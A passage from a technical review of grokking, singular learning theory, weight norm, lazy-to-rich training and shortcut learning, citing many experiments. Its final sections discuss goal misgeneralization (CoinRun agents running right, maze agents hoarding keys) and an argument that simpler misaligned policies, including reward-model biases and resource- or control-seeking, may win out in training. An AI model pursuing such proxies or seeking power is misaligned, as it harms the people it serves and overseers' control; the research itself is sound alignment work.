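The general solution probably also becomes more complex as the modulus grows, because the network needs a position on each circle for every number. Nanda and colleagues' experiments with a modulus of 401 are consistent with this. Networks trained on 10% of the pairs memorized them and never generalized, even though those roughly 16,000 examples outnumber all the pairs for a modulus of 113. Networks trained on 20% generalized immediately.

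A network with enough capacity to memorize its training data doesn't necessarily do so before it generalizes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) calculated that the training labels for half of the division table modulo 113 contain about 43,000 bits of information. Its transformers could store about 0.785 bits per parameter, so about 55,000 parameters should be enough to memorize the labels. But transformers with well over the required capacity still generalized without memorizing first.

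Larger networks did memorize first, because they memorize faster. Song and Ye measured how long their transformers took to learn random labels. Their fitted formula gives about 3,100 epochs if the labels fill half of the network's capacity, but only 37 if they fill a tenth. Networks began to grok consistently near the size at which memorizing became faster than learning the rule.

Their formulas also predicted that above a modulus of about 168, no network size would grok consistently, because the larger dataset takes too long to memorize. At moduli of 197 and 199, no network size they tried produced a delay in all ten runs. A larger dataset can therefore work against memorization both by requiring a more complex solution and by taking longer to memorize.

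More data doesn't always help a network find the rule. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026) notes that studies of critical dataset size often find that networks generalize faster once the dataset exceeds that size. But it also cites experiments on parity (whether a count is odd or even) in which networks generalized from smaller datasets but not from a larger one within the same training budget. A theory that only compares the loss and complexity of memorizing with those of learning the rule would not predict this.

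### Why a crossing does not explain the delay

Under the illustrative costs, memorizing all 3,831 training pairs in Nanda and colleagues' main experiment has a λ of about 1,900, compared with 300 for the rule. The posterior favors the rule before training begins, so the crossing doesn't explain why the network memorizes first and takes thousands of epochs to switch to the rule.

The assumption that SGD behaves like a posterior whose effective sample size grows during training helps explain transient generalization, but it doesn't easily fill this gap. By epoch 1,400, the network has memorized all 3,831 pairs, so memorizing has a λ of 1,900 at any effective sample size. When the losses are equal, the posterior still favors the rule throughout.

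Carroll and colleagues note that lower-order terms can change this. Memorizing would stay ahead until the effective sample size reached 1,000 only if those terms gave it an advantage of about 11,000 in free energy. A prior that gives small weights higher probability would count against memorizing, because memorizing needs a larger norm at this dataset size.

Grokking therefore raises three separate questions: which solution the posterior or the training objective prefers, at what dataset size that preference changes, and how many steps training takes to reach the preferred solution. These are easy to confuse when an experiment runs for a limited number of steps. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi put the critical size at about 25% of the pairs, and Nanda and colleagues saw no generalization after training on 20% for 40,000 epochs. But some of Varma and colleagues' networks generalized fully after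 training on 12% to 16% for millions of epochs. The higher thresholds probably reflect how long the researchers trained their networks, not the dataset size at which memorizing becomes the better solution.

Weight decay raises the same difficulty. Nanda and colleagues' networks, trained on 30% of the pairs with a modulus of 53, never generalized at the usual strength of weight decay but did at five times that strength. They suspect that the stronger decay was needed to make the rule preferable to memorization. Varma and colleagues' theory implies that the strength of the decay affects only how quickly networks generalize, which would mean the first runs were too short. Much longer runs at the usual strength could help distinguish the two explanations.

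The same dataset can also be too small for a network to generalize from early in training but large enough later. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues proved in *Why Do You Grok?* that early in training, while a network behaves as if its features were fixed, it can generalize on modular addition only if it sees a constant fraction of all possible pairs. This result covers networks that treat all the number symbols alike at the start. Once a network can change its features, solutions with bounded weights can generalize from far fewer examples.

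*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) analyzes a small model in which the three questions have separate answers. One input feature always reveals the correct label, but it is weak, with strength ε. Another d features are random noise, which the model can use to fit the training labels by coincidence.

If there are more noise features than examples, the model can fit every label from noise alone, and its test accuracy stays at chance. With more examples than noise features, the model eventually relies on the informative feature if weight decay is weak enough. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and ε = 0.01, the model generalized without weight decay but not with a weight decay of 0.001. So the preferred solution can depend on the strength of weight decay, unlike in Varma and colleagues' theory. The time to learn the informative feature grows roughly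 as 1/ε, but without weight decay, halving ε doesn't change the final solution.

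## What do measurements on grokking networks show?

Whether a network should learn a rule or memorize answers depends on the λ of each solution, and the values above (0.5 per stored example and 300 for the rule) were only illustrative. In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues derived formulas for λ in one kind of small network and estimated the network's LLC while it grokked.

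### Formulas for a quadratic network

The network adds two numbers modulo p. Each number is encoded as a list of p entries, with a 1 in the position for that number and 0 everywhere else, so there are d = 2p inputs. Each of K hidden neurons takes a weighted sum of the inputs and squares it. The p outputs, one for each possible answer, are weighted sums of these squares, and the loss is the squared error.

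A hidden neuron has d incoming weights and p outgoing ones. Because the neuron squares its input, doubling the incoming weights and dividing the outgoing ones by four changes nothing, so one adjustment is always free. If all the other adjustments change the network's function in different ways, λ is half their number:

λ = K(d + p − 1)/2.

This holds while K(d + p − 1) is below p·d(d + 1)/2, the number of coefficients in p quadratic functions of d inputs. In wider networks, λ stays at half the number of coefficients.

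For a network that memorizes, Cullen and colleagues assume that the hidden weights keep their random starting values and only the output weights learn. This makes λ equal to p/2 times the number of independent features the hidden neurons supply. If K is above 2p − 1 but far below p², they place λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. For a network that has learned new features, their general formula gives λ = K(3p − 1)/2. If its solution amounts to only K′ distinct neurons, K′ replaces K.

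Their main experiment used p = 53 and K = 1,024:

| Solution | Formula | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Memorizing, lower bound | p(2p − 1)/2 | 2,782.5 |
| Memorizing, upper bound | pK/2 | 27,136 |
| Learned features, all neurons distinct | K(3p − 1)/2 | 80,896 |
| Learned features, 100 distinct neurons | K′(3p − 1)/2 | 7,900 |

By these figures, the complexity of a generalizing network that uses all its neurons is about three times the upper bound for a memorizing network. A generalizing network is certain to be simpler than a memorizing one only if it uses 35 or fewer distinct neurons, and it can't be simpler if it uses more than 343. The formulas therefore don't establish that the rule has the smaller λ.

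The comparison is also uneven, because the memorizing formula counts only the output weights, while a posterior over the whole network covers the hidden weights too. The figure of 80,896 is too high for this task, which has only 2,809 possible inputs with 53 outputs each. The loss therefore depends on at most 148,877 numbers, and λ at an ordinary minimum can't exceed half that, about 74,400. Cullen and colleagues present the formula as a reference value and note that trained networks may fall below it.

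In their experiments, the final LLC estimate rose linearly with both p and K, even though networks of every width eventually generalized. They infer that a wide network is not just a narrow one with idle neurons added. It is therefore unlikely that the networks use only a small, fixed number of distinct neurons. The rule's complexity could still be below the upper bound for memorizing if the network used fewer than about a third of its neurons, whatever its width. The estimates can't show whether it does, because their absolute size depends on the sampler.

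### How complexity moved during training

The LLC curves are better evidence that the rule is simpler. Cullen and colleagues trained the network from 100 random starts on 40% of the pairs. Training accuracy reached its maximum almost immediately, while accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low. The average LLC estimate rose to a peak during this delay, then fell as the network began to generalize and kept falling for a while after both accuracies had stopped changing. The estimates used only the training pairs, so the test results could not have influenced them.

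The curves looked similar across changes in the modulus, width, learning rate or weight decay. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall in a measure based on how far one can compress a network for a given loss of accuracy. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on the LLC estimator alone.

Total curvature and the LLC estimate followed almost the same course until the network had generalized, so the LLC added little information during the transition. Afterward, total curvature rose while the LLC estimate kept falling.

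The sample size stayed fixed at about 1,120 training pairs, and Cullen and colleagues don't equate sample size with training time. At that size, reducing λ by one lowers the free energy by about 7. This favors the simpler solution at the end of training, but it doesn't explain why the LLC estimate first rose, unless the training loss was still falling enough to compensate.

Cullen and colleagues also measured the severity of grokking by averaging the gap between training and validation accuracy over each run, counting only runs that ended with at least 95% validation accuracy. Higher learning rates produced less severe grokking and lower LLC peaks. They suggest that higher learning rates steer training away from complex solutions, but say they haven't derived this from the theory. Higher learning rates also move the network further in each epoch, which could shorten the delay even if complexity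 played no part.

### Does the free-energy gap set the delay?

Under the Arrhenius law in chemistry, the time a reaction takes grows exponentially with the energy barrier between its starting and final states, divided by the temperature. Lakkapragada's *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tested a similar hypothesis for neural networks, that the time a transition takes depends exponentially on the difference in the network's free energy before and after it.

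Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. Among the networks that grokked, the logarithm of the delay fell slightly as the free-energy difference increased, but the fit was weak. Lakkapragada considers this consistent with the hypothesis. However, the paper defines the difference as the free energy before minus the free energy after, then treats it as negative, although a move to lower free energy would make it positive. It is therefore unclear which slope would have counted against the hypothesis. The analysis also excludes the 332 networks that did not grok, including any that would have grokked after a longer delay.

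The other test used 60 small autoencoders of the kind in which Chen and colleagues found the pentagon and hexagon. The slope was positive here, but a simpler method of detecting transitions gave a negative one. Lakkapragada calls the result inconclusive.

Neither experiment measured a barrier. The difference in free energy between two states doesn't determine how fast a system moves from one to the other. Diamond, for example, has a higher free energy than graphite at room temperature and pressure, but the barrier between them is so high that diamond doesn't noticeably turn into graphite. The weak results are therefore little evidence about whether barriers cause the delay, and Lakkapragada leaves measuring barriers to future work.

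Lakkapragada also checked how LLC estimates change as a problem becomes harder:

| Model | Difficulty | Expected λ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial regression | Degree k, up to 1,000 | About k/2 | Below the expected value |
| Linear network with 100 inputs and outputs | Rank r | 100r − 0.5r² | 87.3r − 0.43r², from a fitted curve |
| ReLU autoencoder | Dimension r of the data | Unknown | Linear in r (R² = 0.998) |

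The linear network results support the estimator well, since its estimates follow the right curve and are only about 13% too low. The autoencoder's straight line has no explanation yet.

For polynomials, Lakkapragada suggests that limiting the inputs to a short interval lets different polynomials compute the same function, but two different polynomials can't agree on a whole interval. A more likely explanation is that high powers of small numbers are tiny. If inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x²⁰ by 1 changes the output by at most a millionth. The true λ still counts that coefficient, but it would barely affect the estimate from a sampler with a realistic tolerance. The 500 examples are also too few to determine all the coefficients at the highest degrees.

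In another experiment, mentioned only in a footnote of the paper, a wide ReLU network that memorized a regression task had a lower LLC than a linear model that generalized. A lower LLC is therefore not a sign of generalization when the architectures differ.

### Leaving the lazy regime

Other explanations of the delay focus on how training changes the network. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that a network memorizes while its features are still close to their random starting values. In this lazy regime, training mostly recombines the existing features. The network generalizes later, once its features have adapted to the task (the rich regime).

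One way to make a network lazy is to multiply its output by a large number α. Small changes to the weights are then enough to fit the training labels, so the training loss falls before the features have changed much.

In the paper's main example, the target is the square of the input's component along one hidden direction in D dimensions. Ignoring constant factors, a network restricted to its starting features needs about D² examples to generalize, while one that learns features needs only about D. With D = 100, that is 10,000 examples versus 100. A network with 1,000 examples could therefore fit them early but generalize only after its features had changed. With enough data, the training and test losses would fall together, and there would be no grokking.

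As predicted, raising α lengthened the delay and lowering it removed the delay. Changing α alone also eliminated grokking in the transformer that Nanda and colleagues had studied. Kumar and colleagues found grokking with plain gradient descent and no weight decay in the polynomial task and in modular arithmetic, and the weight norm increased in both.

The Bayesian account can't explain the effect of α through λ. In a network with ReLU or squaring activations and no biases, multiplying the output by α is equivalent to rescaling the weights, which doesn't change λ. Changing α can therefore add or remove a delay without changing the ranking of solutions by λ.

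### Weight norm

Liu, Michaud and Tegmark linked grokking to the size of a network's weights. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) recounts that they found grokking in networks trained on images, text and molecules when the starting weights were large. In this account, a network with large weights fits the training data quickly, and weight decay then slowly shrinks the weights until the network generalizes.

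Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) analyze this process mathematically in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*. Training first moves quickly to a solution that fits the data, then drifts slowly through other such solutions toward one with a smaller norm. The length of the drift is inversely proportional to the weight decay, so a decay ten times weaker makes the drift ten times as long.

Measurements partly support the account. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), 14 of the 20 runs examined had a substantial delay between memorization and generalization, and in all 14 the norm was smaller at generalization than just after memorization. The norm at memorization did not predict the length of the delay (rank correlation 0.06), but networks whose norm fell faster generalized sooner. This doesn't show that the falling norm caused generalization, and *What Can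 Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal relationship as unclear.

In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, networks grokked while their weight norms rose, so grokking doesn't require shrinking weights. The researchers argue that large starting weights matter because they make a network lazy, and that changing the output scale has the same effect. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) combines the two accounts by treating weight decay as the cause of the move from lazy to rich training. In this theory, weight decay prevents the network from fitting the training labels exactly, and the small remaining error keeps changing the features after the network has memorized.

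### A barrier between two states

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2024) compared grokking in two-layer networks to a first-order phase transition, such as the freezing of water. Water can stay liquid below its freezing point until a crystal forms, even though ice is more stable at that temperature. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) describes their theory as having one minimum for memorizing and another for generalizing. As regularization or training time increases, the generalizing minimum becomes more stable, and the network jumps to it.

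This account is closest to the Bayesian one, since both compare two competing states. It also gives a reason for the delay: a network can stay in the memorizing state after the generalizing one becomes preferable.

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, produced such a delay in a three-layer linear network with 170 parameters. They first used regularization strong enough to stop the network from learning the weaker of two features, then reduced it so that learning both became the better solution. The network stayed with one feature for about 5,500 epochs before suddenly learning the other. A network with random starting weights learned both in about 10 epochs.

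If noise in SGD carries the network over the barrier, it should act like heat, with a temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The logarithm of the waiting time should then increase linearly with the batch size divided by the learning rate. Ersoy and Wiesner found a close fit (R² = 0.991), but they varied only the learning rate, and a lower learning rate would lengthen the wait even if noise played no part.

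The experiment shows that a barrier can delay learning, but the researchers deliberately put the network behind one. A linear network also can't memorize arbitrary labels. In the version most like grokking, they trained the network on only 25 examples. Test error stayed well above training error for about 1,500 epochs, then fell close to it, but the network never memorized its training data.

Evidence from transformers suggests the opposite. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) estimated how many parameter settings give each combination of training loss and test accuracy on arithmetic tasks. They found no entropy barrier, which would be a stage between memorizing and generalizing where far fewer settings are available. They compare the network to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast to crystallize and then changes very slowly. A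 later conference talk with the same title reports that a different optimizer eliminated the delay and reached generalizing solutions with large weights, which is further evidence against the weight-norm account.

*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) summarizes related results in which generalizing solutions fill a much larger volume of parameter space than memorizing ones, but networks trained with AdamW, a common optimizer, stay among the memorizing solutions for a long time. The difference in volume supports the Bayesian ranking without relying on LLC estimates. The long delay shows that AdamW, unlike a posterior sampler, doesn't visit solutions in proportion to their volume.

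A network might also wander at random among solutions with equal loss until it finds one that generalizes. *How to explain grokking* (2024) notes that if moving directly covers a distance in some number of steps, a random walk needs about the square of that number. If memorizing takes 1,000 steps, generalizing would take about a million, as in Power and colleagues' experiment. But Kumar and colleagues' networks grokked under plain gradient descent on the full dataset, which has no sampling noise, so neither a random walk nor noise-driven escape can explain every case.

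### What the accounts explain

Each of the three rival accounts explains something that a ranking by λ leaves out. The lazy-to-rich account explains why memorizing comes first and why the output scale changes the delay. The weight-norm account explains why stronger weight decay often shortens the delay. The first-order account explains how a network can remain at a solution that is no longer preferred.

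Ungrokking is harder to explain with the lazy-to-rich account, which describes how networks leave their random starting features. Varma and colleagues' networks had already learned features for the rule before they returned to memorizing. Their return makes sense if memorizing is the less complex solution on small datasets, whether complexity is measured by λ or by weight norm. Rising norms during generalization are evidence against an account based on shrinking weights, but not against one based on λ.

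The fall in the LLC after both accuracies have leveled off also fits the Bayesian account, as does the late downward drift in the gridworld agents. The lazy-to-rich account doesn't predict this fall. Weight decay could also cause it, and Cullen and colleagues suggest that weight decay was simplifying the network at that stage.

### Where the dispute stands

The October 2026 analysis by Gning and Dohmatob shows that a long delay can occur without a barrier, noise or weight decay. In their model, the weak informative feature contributes through the product of two weights, so its contribution grows very slowly at first, like a mode in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks. The weights on the noise features adjust quickly. When there are fewer noise features than examples, the state that relies on noise features alone is a saddle point. The free energy formula compares minima, so it can't rank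 this state against the generalizing solution.

Without weight decay, the delay is approximately

T = 1/(2ε(1 − d/n)) × log[(1 − θ₀)δ / (θ₀(1 − δ))],

where ε is the strength of the informative feature, d the number of noise features and n the number of examples. θ₀ is the informative feature's starting contribution to the output, and δ is the contribution needed for the chosen test accuracy. With 400 examples, 360 noise features and ε = 0.01, reaching 95% accuracy requires δ = 0.83. If θ₀ is 0.001, this takes about 4,250 units of time.

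Weight decay makes the delay longer in this model. A decay of 0.0001 extends it to about 5,170, and above about 0.00017 the network never reaches 95%. When there are almost as many noise features as examples, generalization also lags behind learning the informative feature, because the remaining weights on noise still cause errors.

Gning and Dohmatob conclude that similar learning curves can have different causes. They suggest that the lazy-to-rich transition may be one example of a more general separation between fast and slow learning. But their model has the informative feature from the start, whereas a network learning modular addition has to construct its features.

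Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, tracked that construction in networks learning addition modulo 31. In all 20 runs, accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to above 90% between steps 4,500 and 12,000, while the training loss varied by less than 8%. They also fitted a separate output layer to the hidden features at each stage, using only the training pairs. This layer reached 90% accuracy on new pairs more than 3,000 steps before the network's own output did, so the features had become useful before the network generalized.

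This is strong evidence that features improve during the delay, as in the lazy-to-rich account. It doesn't rule out a role for weight norm, because these networks started with large first-layer weights and were trained with weight decay. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also proved that features can improve while the loss stays nearly flat, but only for specially constructed starting weights.

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) states that nobody has yet proposed a unified explanation of grokking. One useful experiment would vary the output scale and estimate the LLC in the same runs. Kumar and colleagues did only the first, and Cullen and colleagues only the second. If changing the scale removed the delay without changing the LLC of either the memorizing or the generalizing solution, that would show directly that complexity doesn't set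 the length of the delay.

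## When does training stay with a shortcut?

Networks that grok eventually stop relying on memorized answers, but training can also end with a network that uses a shortcut, or proxy. This is a simple rule that agrees with the intended one on most or all training examples and fails elsewhere. Suppose a network learns to tell water birds from land birds, and nearly all the water birds in its training photographs have water behind them. The network can do well on those photographs by using the background, but it will then misclassify a duck in a field.

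Agents learn shortcuts too. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that generates new levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent keeps its skills in the new levels but pursues a different goal.

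Such an agent still collects many coins by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got 59% of randomly placed coins, while a baseline agent got 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

### Why a shortcut can persist

In the original CoinRun levels, "go right" and "get the coin" always earn the same reward, so adding more of these levels can't show which rule is intended. If the shortcut is simpler, adding levels makes the problem worse, because at equal loss the posterior odds in favor of the simpler solution grow with n.

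The training levels don't determine which shortcut the agent learns, either. Langosco and colleagues tested their agent in levels where it could walk through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it got there, so its goal was to move right, not to reach the wall. Yet the part of the agent that estimates future reward rated positions next to the wall highest. Two parts of the agent had therefore learned different shortcuts from the same levels.

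If the shortcut sometimes fails in training, enough data should remove it. Suppose that the intended rule is always right and has a λ higher by 50, and that the shortcut's confidence matches its accuracy. Ignoring constant terms, the formula for the critical sample size gives:

| Share of examples the shortcut gets wrong | Extra loss of the shortcut | Examples needed for the switch | Counterexamples among them |
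|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.056 | 8,000 | 80 |
| 0.1% | 0.0079 | 71,000 | 71 |
| 0.01% | 0.0010 | 656,000 | 66 |

For a Bayesian learner, then, the number of counterexamples matters much more than their share of the data.

When a network is trained by gradient descent, learning the shortcut also weakens the signal it needs to learn anything else. With the usual classification loss, an example changes the network in proportion to the probability the network gives to wrong answers. With two classes, this probability starts at about 0.5. Once the shortcut has made the network 99% confident, the probability falls to 0.01 for every example the shortcut gets right.

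If the shortcut fits all the data, the signal keeps shrinking toward zero, and the network may never learn the intended feature. If the shortcut fails on 1% of examples, each of those examples still has a signal of 0.99. The average signal toward the intended rule is then about 0.02, and half of it comes from the counterexamples. This is 25 times weaker than at the start, so training slows down but doesn't have to stop. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that this remaining signal can let the counterexamples overcome the shortcut in capable models. However, a network can also remove that signal by memorizing the counterexamples.

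### A linear feature against slabs

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which each input has one simple feature and many complex ones. The simple feature is linear, so a single threshold separates the two classes. The complex features are "slabs", in which the classes alternate in five or seven bands along a line. They measure a feature's complexity by the fewest straight pieces a classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy with that feature.

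At first, every feature predicted the label perfectly. To find out which ones a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values between test examples. Shuffling the linear feature reduced performance to chance, and shuffling all the slabs had no effect. This was true even with 249 slabs and one linear feature. When they removed the linear feature, networks learned the slabs and reached 100% accuracy.

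They found the same thing with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck. Several standard networks used only the digits, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could distinguish the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Next, they made the linear feature predict only 95% of the labels, while the seven-band slabs still predicted all of them. Networks still ignored the slabs and were about 95% accurate on new examples. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had apparently memorized most of the exceptions. The researchers tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay, but none solved the problem.

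Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer relies on a linear feature rather than a three-band slab. After a fixed number of large training steps, the weights on the linear feature are larger by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs, and the weights on the slab have hardly changed. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) adds a proof for another simplified setting.

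It is less clear how often networks ignore complex features so completely in ordinary data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) points out that these demonstrations used partly artificial datasets because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature.

### Gradient starvation

The weakening of the training signal is called gradient starvation. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended it to strong and weak features. They define one feature as starving another if strengthening the first reduces the fully trained network's response to the second, so longer training wouldn't remove the effect. They proved that starvation occurs in a lazy-regime network with two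 classes, two slightly coupled features and weight decay.

Two curved groups of points in a plane illustrate the effect. When no straight line could separate the groups, a network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points, a straight line could just separate them, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate, with a boundary very close to the data. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

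Pezeshki and colleagues' remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on large outputs. The penalty stops the network from becoming extremely confident based on one feature, so the other features keep receiving a training signal.

They tested a variant on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to tell blond hair from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,000 training images, or 0.85%, showed blond men. With standard training, a network classified 94.6% of all test images correctly, but only 40% of those showing blond men, its worst group. The changed penalty raised accuracy in the worst group to 83% and lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%. The dataset therefore contained enough information to do much better on the exceptions. But the changed penalty alters the objective as well as the training signal, and using it involved tuning four settings, so the result doesn't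 show whether a posterior based on the original loss would have kept the shortcut.

Another of their tests, Colored MNIST, involves a different problem. It uses tinted handwritten digits with a quarter of the labels wrong, so the digit's shape can predict only 75% of them. The color matches the label in 80% to 90% of the training images. Relying on color therefore lowers the training loss, and shape is neither more accurate on these images nor simpler. When the colors were mostly reversed at test time, a standard network was right only 23.7% of the time. Spectral decoupling raised this to 68.4%, but the researchers used the test images to choose the settings.

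### Predicting the switch from description length

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tried to predict how much data a network needs before it gives up a shortcut. They use the two-part code of the minimum description length principle, but the receiver already has the inputs, so the sender only has to encode the model and the labels. The expected total length is

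L(p) + N × (average bits per label when using p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe model p and N is the number of training examples. The description is a one-time cost, whereas the cost of inaccurate predictions grows with every label. Unlike the model cost in the code of Urdshals and colleagues, L(p) doesn't grow with the data, but the learner can also choose rougher versions of a model that are cheaper and less accurate.

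For the bird photographs, this predicts three stages. With little data, the learner uses the background. With more, it uses the bird's own features, which take longer to describe but predict better and remain reliable in new locations. With still more, it adds clues about where each photograph was taken, which help it interpret the background. This model is the most accurate on the training distribution but can fail in a new location. The learner is therefore robust only when the amount of data is between a minimum and a maximum.

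To test the prediction, Marty and colleagues trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was at least 5. Each image came from one of two environments. In one, images labeled "small" were green and images labeled "large" were red. In the other, the colors were reversed. In some experiments, a strip of pixels along the edge held a watermark, which was one of K random patterns, and each environment had its own K patterns. A network that memorized the watermarks could identify an image's environment and then use the color to determine the label.

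| Setting | Color alone | Digit shape | Watermark and color |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 75% of images from one environment, no watermark | 75% right | 100% right | Not available |
| B: equal environments, 15% of labels flipped, K = 50 | 50% right | 85% right | 100% right |

In setting A, relying on color gives a loss of 0.81 bits per label, compared with zero for shape. If the shape model took 1,000 more bits to describe than the color model, the switch from color to shape would come at about 1,230 examples. In setting B, relying on shape gives a loss of 0.61 bits per label. If memorizing the 100 watermarks took 10,000 more bits than learning the shapes, the switch from shapes to watermarks would come at about 16,400 examples.

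Marty and colleagues estimated the actual description lengths from learning curves. They trained networks on increasingly large datasets in which only one feature was informative. At each size, they measured how much worse the network predicted the next block of examples than the final network did, then added up the differences. By this measure, a feature has a short description if a network can learn it from few examples. This method, prequential coding, avoids writing down the network's parameters. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) explains that writing them down would require choosing a precision, which affects the tradeoff.

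They then trained new networks on the full images at each dataset size. In setting A, the networks relied on color when the dataset was small and on shape when it was large. In setting B, reliance on shape peaked at intermediate sizes, and with more data the networks relied on the watermarks instead. More data therefore made them less robust, much as longer training made some regression transformers worse on new tasks. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting data can sometimes protect a robust rule.

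The switching points also moved as predicted. Networks gave up color sooner when it was less reliable, turned to the watermarks sooner when shape was less reliable, and turned to them later when there were more patterns to memorize. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. However, the networks changed gradually, not abruptly as the theory predicts.

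This is strong evidence that the amount of data can determine which feature a network uses. The experiment also matches the conditions of the Bayesian prediction more closely than most training experiments do, because the researchers varied the size of the dataset and trained each network until it stopped improving. But they measured a feature's complexity by how many examples the same kind of network needs to learn it when it is the only feature available. The experiment shows that learning curves for individual features can predict which one a network uses when several are available. It doesn't test whether λ would predict this, and it covers only small networks on simple images.

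The theory also suggests that networks in Shah and colleagues' experiment with the unreliable linear feature may have ignored the slabs because they had too few examples, rather than because training failed. The dataset was large enough for networks to learn the slabs when the linear feature was absent, but the theory predicts that they need more data when it is present. Suppose that learning the slabs alone takes m examples, and that until then the loss stays near log 2, the loss from guessing. The slabs then have a description length of about 0.69m nats. With the linear feature, the loss is only 0.069 per example, because the network guesses on just a tenth of the data. The switch to the slabs should therefore come near 10m examples. In setting A, where the shortcut is much less accurate, the same calculation gives about 1.2m. Repeating the experiment with far more data could help show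 whether the obstacle is gradient starvation or too few examples.

### Can a simple policy hold off the best one?

Elliott and colleagues apply the tradeoff to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their designers intend. They note that any theoretical guarantees of safety assume that training gets close enough to an optimal policy, which is safe. They call a policy misaligned if its regret exceeds the allowed gap. By the free energy formula, the posterior can still prefer such a policy to the optimal one if

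δλ > (n/log n) δG,

where δλ is how much simpler the policy is and δG is its extra regret. With a million episodes, a policy with an extra regret of 0.001 stays ahead if its λ is lower by more than 72. With 100 million episodes, the difference has to exceed about 5,400. But a policy with an extra regret of only 0.00001 would then need a difference of just 54, so proxies that rarely cost any reward last longest.

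Elliott and colleagues propose that an agent may fall short of the optimal policy because a simpler policy is the best choice for the amount of data so far, and that the optimal policy may work in a fundamentally different way. The usual explanation is that the optimizer is imperfect or that training ended too soon, and that further training would refine what the agent already does.

Elliott and colleagues extend the argument to reward models, which learn from people's comparisons of answers and then provide the reward for training a language model. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better, or that people like lists, because these patterns are simpler than real quality and fit the comparisons almost as well. Training the language model would then amplify the error. They cite studies that found these biases, but nobody has shown that low complexity causes them. People may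 also have preferred the longer answers in the data, so the pattern would be accurate there, as color is in Colored MNIST.

Their other extension concerns agents trained in many environments. The optimal policy would recognize each environment and act accordingly. But gaining resources or control helps in many environments, and a policy that always does this might be simpler than a large collection of specialized ones. Despite its higher regret, the simpler policy could then get more posterior weight than the optimal one.

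In the closest experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys in a maze that had twice as many chests as keys, and rewarded it only for opening chests. When they then made keys twice as common as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that this happened partly because keys gave the agent a more frequent target than chests did. They did not measure the complexity of either goal.

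The parts of Elliott and colleagues' argument have very different levels of support:

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The formula holds for optimal policies | Proof, assuming no episode can beat the best expected return from its starting position |
| It holds for simpler policies that are only locally best | Proof, but only under a further condition that needs checking case by case |
| Agents trained by SGD move from simple policies to complex ones | Experiments in one gridworld |
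| SGD stays with a policy for as long as the posterior prefers it | Open question |
| Reward models learn crude patterns because these are simpler | Conjecture |
| Agents seek resources because doing so is simpler than specializing | Conjecture |

Their definition of misalignment is also too broad, because it includes a clumsy agent with the right goal if that agent loses enough reward. It is too narrow as well, since the original CoinRun agent could have almost no regret in its training levels and would therefore count as aligned.

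### Feature strength, input encoding and simple rules that work

Langosco and colleagues proposed that agents learn proxies because the proxies are simpler or provide more frequent rewards, but they did not test either idea. In another of their mazes, an agent trained to find a yellow line later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Color and shape had been equally reliable in training, and neither is obviously the simpler goal. Color may have been easier to use because images encode it directly in each pixel.

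*When Data Imbalance Helps* describes earlier work by Hermann and colleagues that similarly distinguishes how well a feature predicts the labels from how easily a network can extract it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) equates shortcuts with the patterns that a network in the lazy regime learns fastest.

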